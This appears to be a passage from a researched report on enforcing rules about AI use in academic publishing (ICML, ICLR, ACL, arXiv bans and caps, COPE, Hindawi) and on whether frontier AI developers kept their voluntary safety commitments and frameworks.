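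This was careful work, but it did little to enforce ICLR's other announced rule, on undisclosed AI use. An author can disclose a chatbot's help and still cite a paper that does not exist, or have a chatbot write nearly everything without saying so and get every reference right. About 7,000 submissions carried no statement about AI. Even if all 779 rejections had fallen on those papers, eight out of nine would have escaped rejection. Many of their authors may not have used AI, but ICLR had no good way to find out which ones had.

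ICLR also punished reviewers less severely than it had threatened. In November, it warned that people who posted very poor AI-written reviews could have their own papers rejected. It then ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could consider this when reporting low-quality reviews, and reviewers they reported repeatedly will not review for ICLR again. ICLR did not report rejecting any papers for this reason. If the estimate of 21% was roughly right, about 16,000 reviews were entirely AI-written, some twenty times as many as ICML punished. But ICLR had allowed reviewers to use AI, so even a correct detection did not prove a violation.

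ICLR has tried to create better evidence for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to also submit their own initial assessment and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between that assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation. Chairs can then compare the two documents instead of guessing from the review's style, though they still have to take reviewers' word that they wrote the initial assessment themselves.

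The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conference on language processing, found the same problem with references much later in the process, while checking the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026. More than 100 cited non-existent work. Human experts confirmed each case, and ACL rejected the papers, although they had passed peer review and some authors might already have arranged their travel. It did not have to prove that anyone had used AI because, its chairs wrote, an invented reference breaks the rules whether a person or a model produced it.

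### A year's ban from arXiv

A conference can reject a paper, but its authors can usually still post it online. In physics, mathematics and computer science, they mostly use arXiv, a free preprint server that has operated since 1991. In some fields, a paper on arXiv now brings an author nearly as much attention as one in a journal, so losing the right to post there is a serious penalty.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced on social media that authors could lose access to arXiv for a year if there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a language model had produced. His examples were invented references and a chatbot's remarks to the author, such as a note to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". In his view, such evidence means that readers can't trust anything else in the paper, as Research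 Information reports.

The rule does not forbid authors to use AI, and it deliberately sets a high threshold for punishment. Clumsy sentences, suspicious adjectives and ordinary mistakes are not enough, since careful people make mistakes too. But a leftover message from the chatbot proves carelessness, because anyone who had read the paper through would have removed it. Nobody has to estimate how much of the text AI wrote.

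In an interview with CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained how the ban works. Software flags suspect papers, and readers can report papers that have already appeared. Someone at arXiv must then decide each case, and authors can appeal. Sigurðsson described the ban as a way to enforce standards that arXiv already had.

Dietterich said that after the one-year ban, authors must have any further paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before they post it on arXiv. Ars Technica (2026) described this requirement as permanent. Sigurðsson gave a milder account in July. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in "a number of cases", depending on the offence. It usually lifts all restrictions after three papers that meet the condition. Relying on outside peer review to check work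 by authors it no longer trusts seems sensible, since arXiv's own moderators do not review papers in depth.

Like ICML, arXiv normally holds all of a paper's authors responsible, but it makes exceptions where this would be absurd. If someone adds a researcher's name to a paper without asking, the researcher has not agreed to answer for it, and arXiv would generally report the offender to their university. Some physics papers have thousands of authors. If one member of such a team posted a bad paper without permission, arXiv would leave the main punishment to the team and might suspend only that member.

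A co-author also has a better chance of preventing a violation at arXiv than at ICML, because the evidence is in the paper itself, which everyone who signed it could have read. The doctoral student in the earlier example could not inspect her colleague's review, but she could check the reference list of their joint paper.

### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the aim of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). He argued that thousands of papers with invented references probably reach arXiv every year, and its staff would have to judge each one and answer the appeals. If they punish only a few authors, others will learn that the risk is small.

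The data support his claim about the size of the problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in papers from arXiv and three other repositories, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone did not exist. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

The work may be feasible. If arXiv had to judge 5,000 papers a year at half an hour each, that would take 2,500 hours before any appeals, somewhat more than one full-time employee could manage. An organisation of arXiv's importance could probably find the money for that. But its staff and volunteers are already stretched, and handling bans would take time away from the submission queue.

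Richardson's point about incentives also applies more to some authors than to others. Checking a reference list takes an hour or two, so an honest but hurried researcher gains little by skipping it and could lose a year of posting to arXiv. Even a small risk of that might change the researcher's habits. The risk will matter much less to paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or to people with no reputation in the field to protect.

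A ban can be useful against those people even if it deters nobody, because it stops them from submitting. Sigurðsson seems to have had this in mind when he said, as quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, that the extra penalty was "largely to throttle" the worst submissions, so that the same people could not keep trying. If a few authors send a large share of the bad papers, suspending them would help the moderators a good deal, even if most violations went unpunished.

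It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because arXiv does not seem to have published the number of bans. In October, the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) carried a summary of a report in *Nature*. The summary said that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over invented references, but gave no figure. Sigurðsson did not give CERN Courier one either. Without a count, authors cannot estimate their risk and outsiders cannot test Richardson's objection. ICML's precise figures are much more useful for both purposes.

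### Two papers a month

Since October 1, arXiv has allowed each person to submit no more than two new papers in a calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. These limits apply whether or not there is evidence of wrongdoing. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

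The main reason was volume. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. About 300 volunteer moderators now handle around 1,000 papers a day. Moderators had always been able to restrict people who submitted far too much, but they rarely needed to when writing a paper took months.

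Dietterich's second reason, which Gault (2026) quotes, was that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, while good papers waited for days or weeks. Many of the new submissions were "thin papers of narrow scope" or came from splitting one study into several papers. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it tightened its rules on review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it stopped treating a university email address as sufficient for new authors, who now also need an established author's endorsement.

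The cap of two submissions a month is easy to enforce because software can count them. It is also crude, since a researcher with three good papers in October must hold one until November, while someone with two worthless papers can submit both. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science reaching the public each month now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people are doing. She also notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University disagreed that the cap would hold back research, since even two preprints a month are a lot of work.

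The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomer's blog, predicted that large collaborations would divide submissions among their members. This is harmless and probably necessary for them, since a team of a thousand people may well produce three papers in a month. But the limit therefore restrains people who work alone much more than people with many co-authors.

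arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September.

The cap may still have slowed the growth in submissions. They had risen from about 30,000 a month between March and July to over 40,000 in September. Had they kept growing at the July-to-September rate of about 16% a month, they would have reached some 46,800 in October. On that comparison, the cap could have prevented more than 4,000 submissions. But two months are too few to establish a trend, and conference deadlines and university terms also shift papers from one month to another, so the true effect could just as well be zero. Comparing several more months with the same months in earlier years would give a better estimate.

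Total submissions are also the wrong measure of the cap, which was meant to keep a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time. It can do that even while the number of people submitting one or two papers keeps growing. Better measures would be how many papers came from people at the limit, how many the moderators rejected, and how long a good paper had to wait. In October nearly 4,000 papers were in the queue, about four days' work at the current rate.

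### What each body had to prove

Each of these bodies acted alone and withheld something it already controlled. They also limited themselves to facts that a second person could check.

| Body | What it had to establish | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | A Policy A reviewer's text contained the paper's two phrases | A place at the conference for the paper that nominated the reviewer |
| ICLR | A paper cited work that does not exist | A place at the conference |
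| ACL | An accepted paper cited work that does not exist | A place it had already granted |
| arXiv (ban) | Authors left in an invented reference or a chatbot's remark | Posting for a year |
| arXiv (cap) | Someone had already submitted two papers that month | Further submissions until the next month |

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, ran an AI-text detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, and 273 of them scored 100%. The organisers cautioned that this score meant the software had rated every passage as likely to contain some AI-written text, not that AI had written all of it. Neither an author nor the organisers can prove whether a disputed score is right, whereas both can search for a paper if the dispute is about a reference.

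Medical editors did much the same with clinical trials, enforcing registration dates but mostly letting changed outcomes pass. A narrow rule is easier to apply fairly, but it misses a lot. The rules in the table catch careless authors more reliably than dishonest ones. One of the papers that Kretschmer reviewed for SODA had a polished opening and empty proofs, and it could have passed every check if its references were real and its authors had deleted the chatbot's remarks.

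Rejected authors can also post their papers elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that reviews papers with AI, told *Nature* that the papers arXiv turns away will go to other servers, which will then have to deal with them. The checks also become outdated quickly. Sigurðsson told *CERN Courier* that there are plenty of possible tools, but they are hard to test and put into service because the AI models soon change and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does.

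## Who holds journals and publishers to the rules?

A journal or conference can punish authors by refusing their papers, but nobody has similar power over a journal. When the Oxford team complained about switched outcomes in clinical trials, the journals that had published the trials also decided whether to print the complaints. A reader who can't resolve a complaint with an editor can write to the journal's owner and, if the journal is a member, to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). COPE is probably the closest thing journals have to a supervisor, although it has denied being one for much of its history.

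### Four rulebooks

COPE began in April 1997 as an informal meeting of editors. Mike Farthing had come across four cases of misconduct in his first year as editor of *Gut*, a medical journal, and wondered whether this was unusual. He found that it wasn't, as the editors at the meeting had between them seen problems ranging from fraud to authorship disputes. According to COPE's history, Richard Smith, then editor of *The BMJ*, wrote that they would be "delighted" if the profession made the new body unnecessary. But its membership grew from about 90 in 2000 to 14,813 in September 2025.

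The editors issued their first guidelines in 1999. Under the 2004 Code of Conduct, editors were to take all reasonable steps to have allegations of misconduct properly investigated, and outsiders could complain to COPE about a member editor if the journal's own procedure had failed. In 2007, according to COPE, the committee separated minimum standards, which it expected every member to meet, from more ambitious "best practice".

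In 2017 COPE replaced both documents with the Core Practices, ten short headings that each link to more detailed guidance. It did so partly because "code" sounded legal and partly because critics had found the old texts too specific in some areas and not specific enough in others.

The rules were still mandatory, because the regulations that COPE (2021) adopted required every member to agree to comply with the Core Practices as a condition of joining. But the rules had become less precise. When a rule is only a heading, it is hard for a journal to be sure it has complied or for a complainant to prove it hasn't.

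COPE retired the Core Practices in 2024 and brought back a mandatory Code in July 2026, along with Core Principles for problems that no guidance covers yet. Some of the new Code's requirements are still vague, such as those to uphold COPE's reputation and actively promote diversity. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, told The Scholarly Kitchen that the committee would look for good-faith effort on diversity and would probably start by offering support.

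### Why the Code has no AI clause

The 2026 Code has no separate provision on AI. Ridgway said this was partly deliberate, because AI tools and detection software change so quickly that a specific clause might be out of date before COPE published it. Journals also differ in how much AI use they accept. COPE expects to deal with AI under general principles such as transparency and accountability, and has appointed a vice chair, Tim Kersjes, to lead its work on the subject.

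These are good reasons not to write a single rule for authors. Elsevier allows authors to polish an article with a chatbot and *Wutaishan Research* rejects articles polished that way, so no one rule could suit both. But COPE could have required every member journal to publish an AI policy, whatever the policy allows, and to follow up credible reports that an author broke it. These duties would not become outdated when a new model appeared. COPE's 2023 position on AI mainly concerns what authors must do, so a reader who thinks a journal has ignored its own AI policy has to argue from general principles.

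### What happens to a complaint

Suppose a reader finds a chatbot's leftover remarks in a published article and reports them to the journal. Nobody replies for six months, so she complains to COPE. Under the procedure in COPE's *Frequently asked questions from the Facilitation and Integrity Subcommittee*, last updated in 2021, her complaint would go through these steps:

1. A freelance officer checks that COPE can take the case. The journal itself must be a member, and its publisher's membership is not enough. COPE also declines cases that a journal is actively handling, that are before a court or a university inquiry, or that merely dispute an editor's decision to reject a paper.
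2. A member of the subcommittee asks the journal how it dealt with her report.
3. The subcommittee compares the journal's steps with COPE's guidance and sends both sides a written summary. If it finds fault, it recommends changes.
4. If the journal does not respond adequately, the subcommittee refers the case to COPE's trustees, who can consider sanctions.

The review can take several months. COPE promises the complainant an update every four weeks and asks her not to discuss the case on social media or blogs in the meantime.

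COPE does not investigate the article. It could conclude that the journal should have answered her, but it would not rule on whether a chatbot wrote the text, and it cannot order a retraction. This is probably unavoidable for a body that has a few employees and whose members work in every field of research. A journal can therefore follow every step correctly, reach a poor decision about the paper, and face no action from COPE.

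Before 2017, COPE had no formal penalties. It said that "the absence of any defined enforcement mechanism" had often frustrated its complaints work. Under the present policy, three trustees with no conflict of interest review a case and propose what to do, and the full board votes. COPE normally starts with a private letter to the journal and publisher, then moves to probation, and finally revokes membership. A member facing expulsion can argue its case first and may reapply later. COPE calls sanctions a last resort because it has no influence over a journal it has removed.

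COPE criticises journals for being slow, but its own complaints process has been under review since January 2023. In its *Trustees Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which the chair signed in September 2025, the trustees expected to launch a new version by the end of that year. In the summer of 2026, Ridgway was still saying that revised membership terms and a new remit for the subcommittee would appear soon. They do not seem to have appeared by early December, nearly four years after the review began.

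### A letter to Elsevier

COPE keeps its sanctions cases confidential, at least in the early stages, so outsiders rarely learn about them. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported one exception in *COPE threatens Elsevier journal with sanctions for clear breakdown before seven retractions* (2024).

The case concerned ten papers by Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto in Elsevier's *Journal of the Neurological Sciences*. Sato had fabricated data on a large scale, and journals have retracted 119 of his papers. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland and his colleagues wrote to the journal about two of the papers in 2017 and raised concerns about the other eight over the next two years. They made little progress and asked COPE for help in 2020. That June, Elsevier said the journal had decided to retract the papers.

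Two years later the journal had retracted none of the papers. Grey's group went back to COPE, which reviewed the case again and wrote to Elsevier in July 2023, describing a "clear breakdown" in the journal's speed and transparency, or in its communication with the publisher. COPE noted that the papers reported research on human patients and gave the journal until 31 January 2024 to improve, after which it would consider further sanctions. The journal retracted seven papers that December.

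COPE's threat seems to have worked within five months. Grey thought COPE's involvement was "probably pivotal". He also thought nothing would have happened if his group had not kept asking COPE about the case, and the dates support this view. The retractions came about six years after the first complaint and three and a half years after the journal made its decision. Other researchers cited the seven papers about two dozen times during those three and a half years.

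Three papers remained unretracted. A university inquiry had recommended retracting one of them, but Grey said an Elsevier employee had implied there were not enough grounds to retract the three. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it was still investigating.

One case cannot show how well the process usually works, but this one was about as favourable as COPE could expect, because the author was notorious, the complainants were persistent and expert, and the publisher had already agreed to act. A reader with little spare time and only one suspicious paper to report would probably have given up.

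### Undisclosed AI as grounds for retraction

COPE has more influence over ordinary editorial decisions through its retraction guidelines, which many editors consult when a paper is in doubt. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the August 2025 version now recommends retracting papers with "any form of misrepresentation". COPE's examples are deception, fraud, fictitious authorship and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence".

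Taken literally, the guideline on undisclosed AI could cover an author who forgot to mention that a chatbot had tidied the introduction. Few authors whose papers show signs of AI text declare it, so an editor who applied the guideline that way would have many papers to consider. Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, offers a narrower reading in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. In her summary, an editor needs clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or misrepresented, and undisclosed AI is one way that can happen. Her reading is more sensible, because undisclosed AI use makes findings worthless if a chatbot invented the data but doesn't affect them if it only fixed the grammar. Editors will still have to judge which cases warrant retraction, and they will probably disagree.

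The guidelines also advise editors not to delay a retraction because the authors are slow to cooperate or a university has not finished its inquiry. When an investigation will take several months, COPE's new companion guidance recommends publishing an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while the journal looks into a paper.

Grey welcomed much of this but thought the timing "too vague". He wanted journals to publish the notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the guidelines set no time limit because decisions can take very different lengths of time. That is true, but Grey was asking for a limit on the period after the decision, when the journal only has to write and post a notice. In the Sato case that period lasted three and a half years. COPE could set a deadline of, say, six weeks for this step without hurrying investigations.

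### How often do journals act on complaints about AI?

Hardly any figures exist on how journals and publishers are held to the rules. COPE published a breakdown of the complaints it had handled in 2023, listing the ten types with at least five cases each. The most common were the handling of retractions and expressions of concern (20 cases), the integrity of published work (14), errors in articles (13) and plagiarism (11). AI was not on the list. The ten types account for 93 cases, or roughly one for every 150 members. That could be because most journals handle complaints well, or because few people think it worth writing to COPE.

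Chatbots were new in 2023, and most journals had only just written policies on them. A complaint about AI-written text could also have been counted as one about integrity or errors. We therefore can't conclude that AI causes few disputes.

Retraction records have the same problem. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, a post on the blog of the publisher MDPI, sorts the retractions of 2025 by their main cause. Compromised peer review and paper mills accounted for 43%, citation problems for 23%, and manipulated images or data for 15%. All other causes, including AI, made up the remaining 19%. But the analysts classified each paper by its most serious breach, so a chatbot-written paper accepted through fake reviews would count under peer review. Some of the citation cases involved nonexistent references, which could also be a sign of AI. The post adds that publishers may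 word their notices vaguely to avoid legal claims, so readers cannot always tell why a paper was retracted.

How quickly journals act on complaints is even harder to measure, because a retraction notice need not say when somebody first complained. Editors have a fair excuse for some of the delay. In COPE's *Complaints about integrity in published research*, they describe how long it takes to work out which complaints are credible, especially those from social media, and some journals give priority to articles less than six years old. If journals published the dates of each complaint and decision, outsiders could tell careful investigation from neglect.

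### Hindawi and the price of checking

Neglect can also be profitable. Hindawi, an open-access publisher, let anyone read its articles for free and charged authors a fee for each one. Many of the articles appeared in special issues, which are collections on one topic that a guest editor puts together. The publisher Wiley bought Hindawi in January 2021 for $298 million, according to Journalology's *Delisted* (2023).

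Suppose a publisher charges $2,000 an article and has 200 suspicious-looking submissions. Rejecting them all would cost it $400,000 in fees. Publishing them would carry a 5% chance of a scandal that costs $5 million, an expected loss of $250,000. A publisher that cared only about money would publish them. If closer reading by outsiders raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the same publisher would do better to reject them.

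The psychologist Dorothy Bishop reports on her blog, deevybee (2023), that outside volunteers had been posting warnings on the website PubPeer since 2021. They left thousands of comments on papers in hundreds of Hindawi special issues, and three anonymous contributors sometimes posted more than 100 a day. Another volunteer, Nick Wise of Cambridge, investigated a single Hindawi journal whose output had grown sharply. Publishers that earn a fee per article make more money when output rises, but Wise said in Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022) that publishers should treat a tenfold rise in a journal's output as a red flag.

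Hindawi's own integrity staff eventually began to investigate one special issue. In September 2022 Wiley announced about 500 retractions for manipulated peer review, and Hindawi paused all special issues from mid-October to mid-January. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) reports that the pause cost $9 million in revenue in one quarter. Wiley's shares fell about 16% the day the news came out, in March 2023.

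Later that month Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from its Web of Science citation index. A delisted journal loses its impact factor, and Times Higher Education predicted in *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate’s Web of Science* that academics would shun the affected titles as a result. Submissions to them did fall. Wiley later closed four Hindawi journals that paper mills had badly compromised. By December Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 articles in a year, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reports that Wiley dropped the Hindawi name and expected to lose $35–40 million in revenue that financial year. The expected loss was about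 an eighth of what Wiley had paid for Hindawi.

Wiley blamed "sophisticated paper mill activity" in *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2023), but some of the papers were crude. Bishop called the nearly 300 articles in two special issues "mostly meaningless gobbledegook", and one notorious paper used capital Ts as the error bars in a graph. The research-integrity blog jamesclaims points out in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that paper mills and special-issue scams were already well known, and that Wiley took 20 months after buying Hindawi to notice the problem.

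The volunteers probably deserve most of the credit for starting the clean-up. Hindawi announced the first retractions and paused its special issues months before investors or Clarivate reacted, and it gave up real money to do so. The financial damage and the delistings then gave Wiley strong reasons to finish the job. Most of the retractions came afterwards, though some would have followed anyway as the investigation proceeded. The penalty fell on Wiley as the buyer. Hindawi's former owners had sold the company before anyone counted the bad papers, so they kept any money they had made from papers they failed to check.

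Since then publishers have put more effort into screening submissions. Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) describes a study for the publishers' trade association, which found that joint efforts were stopping about 1,000 paper-mill submissions a month before publication. Screening looks like a better investment once buyers and authors have seen the damage a scandal does.

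### Can COPE police the members who pay for it?

COPE depends on its members for nearly all its money. In 2024 it recorded £638,162 of income, including £82,853 in subscriptions it had waived, which it counts as both income and a grant. Of the remaining £555,309, £551,582 (99%) came from subscriptions. Its trustees list the loss of subscription income as one of the charity's main risks.

Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, thinks this arrangement cannot work. In University Affairs' *A failure to COPE*, he describes a dispute with a journal that accepted his essay and then pulled it. The publisher said it had submitted the matter to COPE and incorrectly claimed to be bound by COPE's advice. He never saw the submission or COPE's reply because COPE keeps its exchanges with members confidential. After the essay came out, he complained that the journal had broken their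 settlement. The publisher, as far as he could tell, ignored COPE's request for information, and seven months later COPE sided with the publisher.

MacEachern warns of "ethics laundering", in which a publisher can say that it follows COPE's code, claim that COPE approved its conduct, and rely on confidentiality to stop anyone from checking. His article gives only his side and leaves out the details of the dispute, so readers cannot tell whether COPE decided correctly, but his complaint about the procedure does not depend on that.

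The largest publishers then paid £54,579 a year. If that rate still applied, one such publisher would supply about a tenth of COPE's subscription income, and losing it would hurt COPE financially. Publishers' employees also help to run COPE. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, announced that its head of editorial ethics had been elected as a trustee for 2026 to 2029. COPE's rules limit this influence somewhat by allowing each member no more than one employee on the board and barring trustees with a conflict of interest from the panel that reviews a sanctions case. These rules guard against trustees protecting their own employers, but they do less about an interest that all the publishers on the board share, such as keeping penalties mild.

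Daniel Kulp, then COPE's treasurer, replied in the comments under the article. He wrote that COPE does not sell memberships, because applicants must meet its standards, and that its role is to educate editors and help settle disputes, not to act as a court. He added that people of good faith often disagree about ethical questions, so losing a complaint does not necessarily mean that anyone was dishonest.

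There is a good argument for Kulp's position. An expelled journal loses the COPE logo and access to COPE's advice, but it can keep publishing and even keep using the guidelines, which are free to everyone. COPE would lose its only channel to the editor. Advice also reaches thousands of editors who never face a complaint and just want to know what to do about a suspicious image. Four times a year, members bring anonymised cases to a forum, and COPE publishes summaries that other editors can consult. Much of this would be harder if editors feared that asking for help might start a disciplinary case.

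Money limits COPE too. It ended 2024 with reserves of £343,304, roughly half a year's spending. Its trustees rate the risk of a lawsuit over its advice as only low to medium because, they say, COPE does not adjudicate. If it began ruling against journals, it would need lawyers it could hardly afford. Independent funding could remove the conflict of interest, but would not by itself give COPE anything that journals badly want. Clarivate could hurt Hindawi's journals because authors care about impact factors, but few authors choose a journal for its COPE membership.

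Kulp's side is right that expulsion would achieve little in most cases, but none of this justifies so much secrecy. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for scholarly articles, publishes a list of members it has expelled for breaking its terms, with dates and reasons. COPE could do the same, or at least publish figures without naming anyone. MacEachern asked Kulp how often COPE sides with the complainant, how often members then comply, and whether it had ever sanctioned anyone. He got no reply under the article.

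## What have frontier AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

Frontier AI developers have made their promises mostly to governments and the public, and unlike journals that belong to COPE, which must answer to it, they largely judge for themselves whether they have kept them. The White House obtained the first major set of promises in 2023. Public documents suggest that the companies had kept a little over half of them by the end of 2024, and that the largest developers did better. But in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, withdrew a promise to pause its work, and outside evaluators could publish only part of what they learned about how fast its models were improving.

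### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. In short, they agreed to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming
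2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it)
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-made sound and images
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
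8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and disease, and help the public understand it

The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. A company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed it without ever having to do anything. The September text closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

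The promises also vary widely in precision. Anyone can check whether a company pays for reports of vulnerabilities. But the seventh promise, in which companies "commit generally" to goals such as protecting children and advancing privacy, gives no way to tell when a company has done enough.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (proceedings of the AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics, 2025). They took the wording of each question from the commitments. For example, the promise about weights became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which employees can reach the weights.

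Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled their disagreements. They used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 4. The average score was 53%.

| Companies | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum? | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 83%, 80%, 77%, 73%, 67%, 67% |
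| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 53%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 43%, 37%, 37%, 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

(The paper's text lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got full marks. The average for rewarding reports of vulnerabilities was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

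The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking, but it is inflated because half the companies made no sound or image models and so passed most of the questions without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still good. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which isn't surprising, since describing a product's abilities also helps to sell it.

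A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might have good reasons to say little about how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company passed each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

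Scoring a point does not prove that a company kept its promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. Differences in judgement could explain the one-question gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for that.

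The scores also don't measure what the promises achieved. OpenAI, for example, might have hired red-teamers without making any promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. Such reports would take little effort, and the team could have used them to answer many of the 480 questions it had to research company by company.

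### What can the Frontier Model Forum require?

The top six companies in the table were then the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association of developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Forum membership may not explain this, because the same six companies were among the seven that first signed the White House commitments, in July 2023. They are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write safety documents. Inflection, the seventh signer, stayed out of the Forum and scored 37%, but one company is not enough to separate the effect of joining from those of size or early interest. The rubric itself favoured members only slightly, awarding one point, worth about 3 percentage points, largely on the basis of Forum membership,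 because members share information about risks there.

The Forum's technical reports discuss how companies can put their safety policies into practice. Wang and colleagues think the Forum partly intended these reports to help members meet their voluntary commitments. The reports are advice, like most of what COPE publishes, and a company that ignores them breaks no rule.

Stricter rules would not necessarily give the Forum much more power. It could, for example, make safety testing a condition of membership and expel a company that refused. But if it expelled Google, Google could still train and sell models. Google would lose some information about risks and some credibility with governments, and the Forum would lose a founder. The Forum's members would also be writing the rule for themselves, unlike the medical editors who demanded in 2004 that other people register their trials.

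### From Seoul to the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A few had already done so. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September.

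This promise is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a policy. Four companies later joined the original sixteen signatories. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey last updated that December, found policies from twelve companies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one a year and a half after the summit.

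The twelve policies have much in common, but the commitments that would burden developers most are less common. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model and explain how the company may revise the policy. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

The frameworks also vary in the strength of their wording, which a simple count of them would miss. Meta says in its policy that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

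### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example, because its threshold for biological and chemical weapons is fairly specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the second version, which was current at the end of 2025. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the description.
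2. The company sets a threshold. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
3. Staff test the model and try to draw out its full abilities, since a model that refuses to answer one question may answer another version of it.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it, and must keep the model appropriately secure while developing it.

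A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards while developing such a model, even if it never plans to release it.

The framework measures how much a model helps a would-be attacker compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This baseline is sensible because if testers compared each new model with last year's, every increase might look small while the total kept growing.

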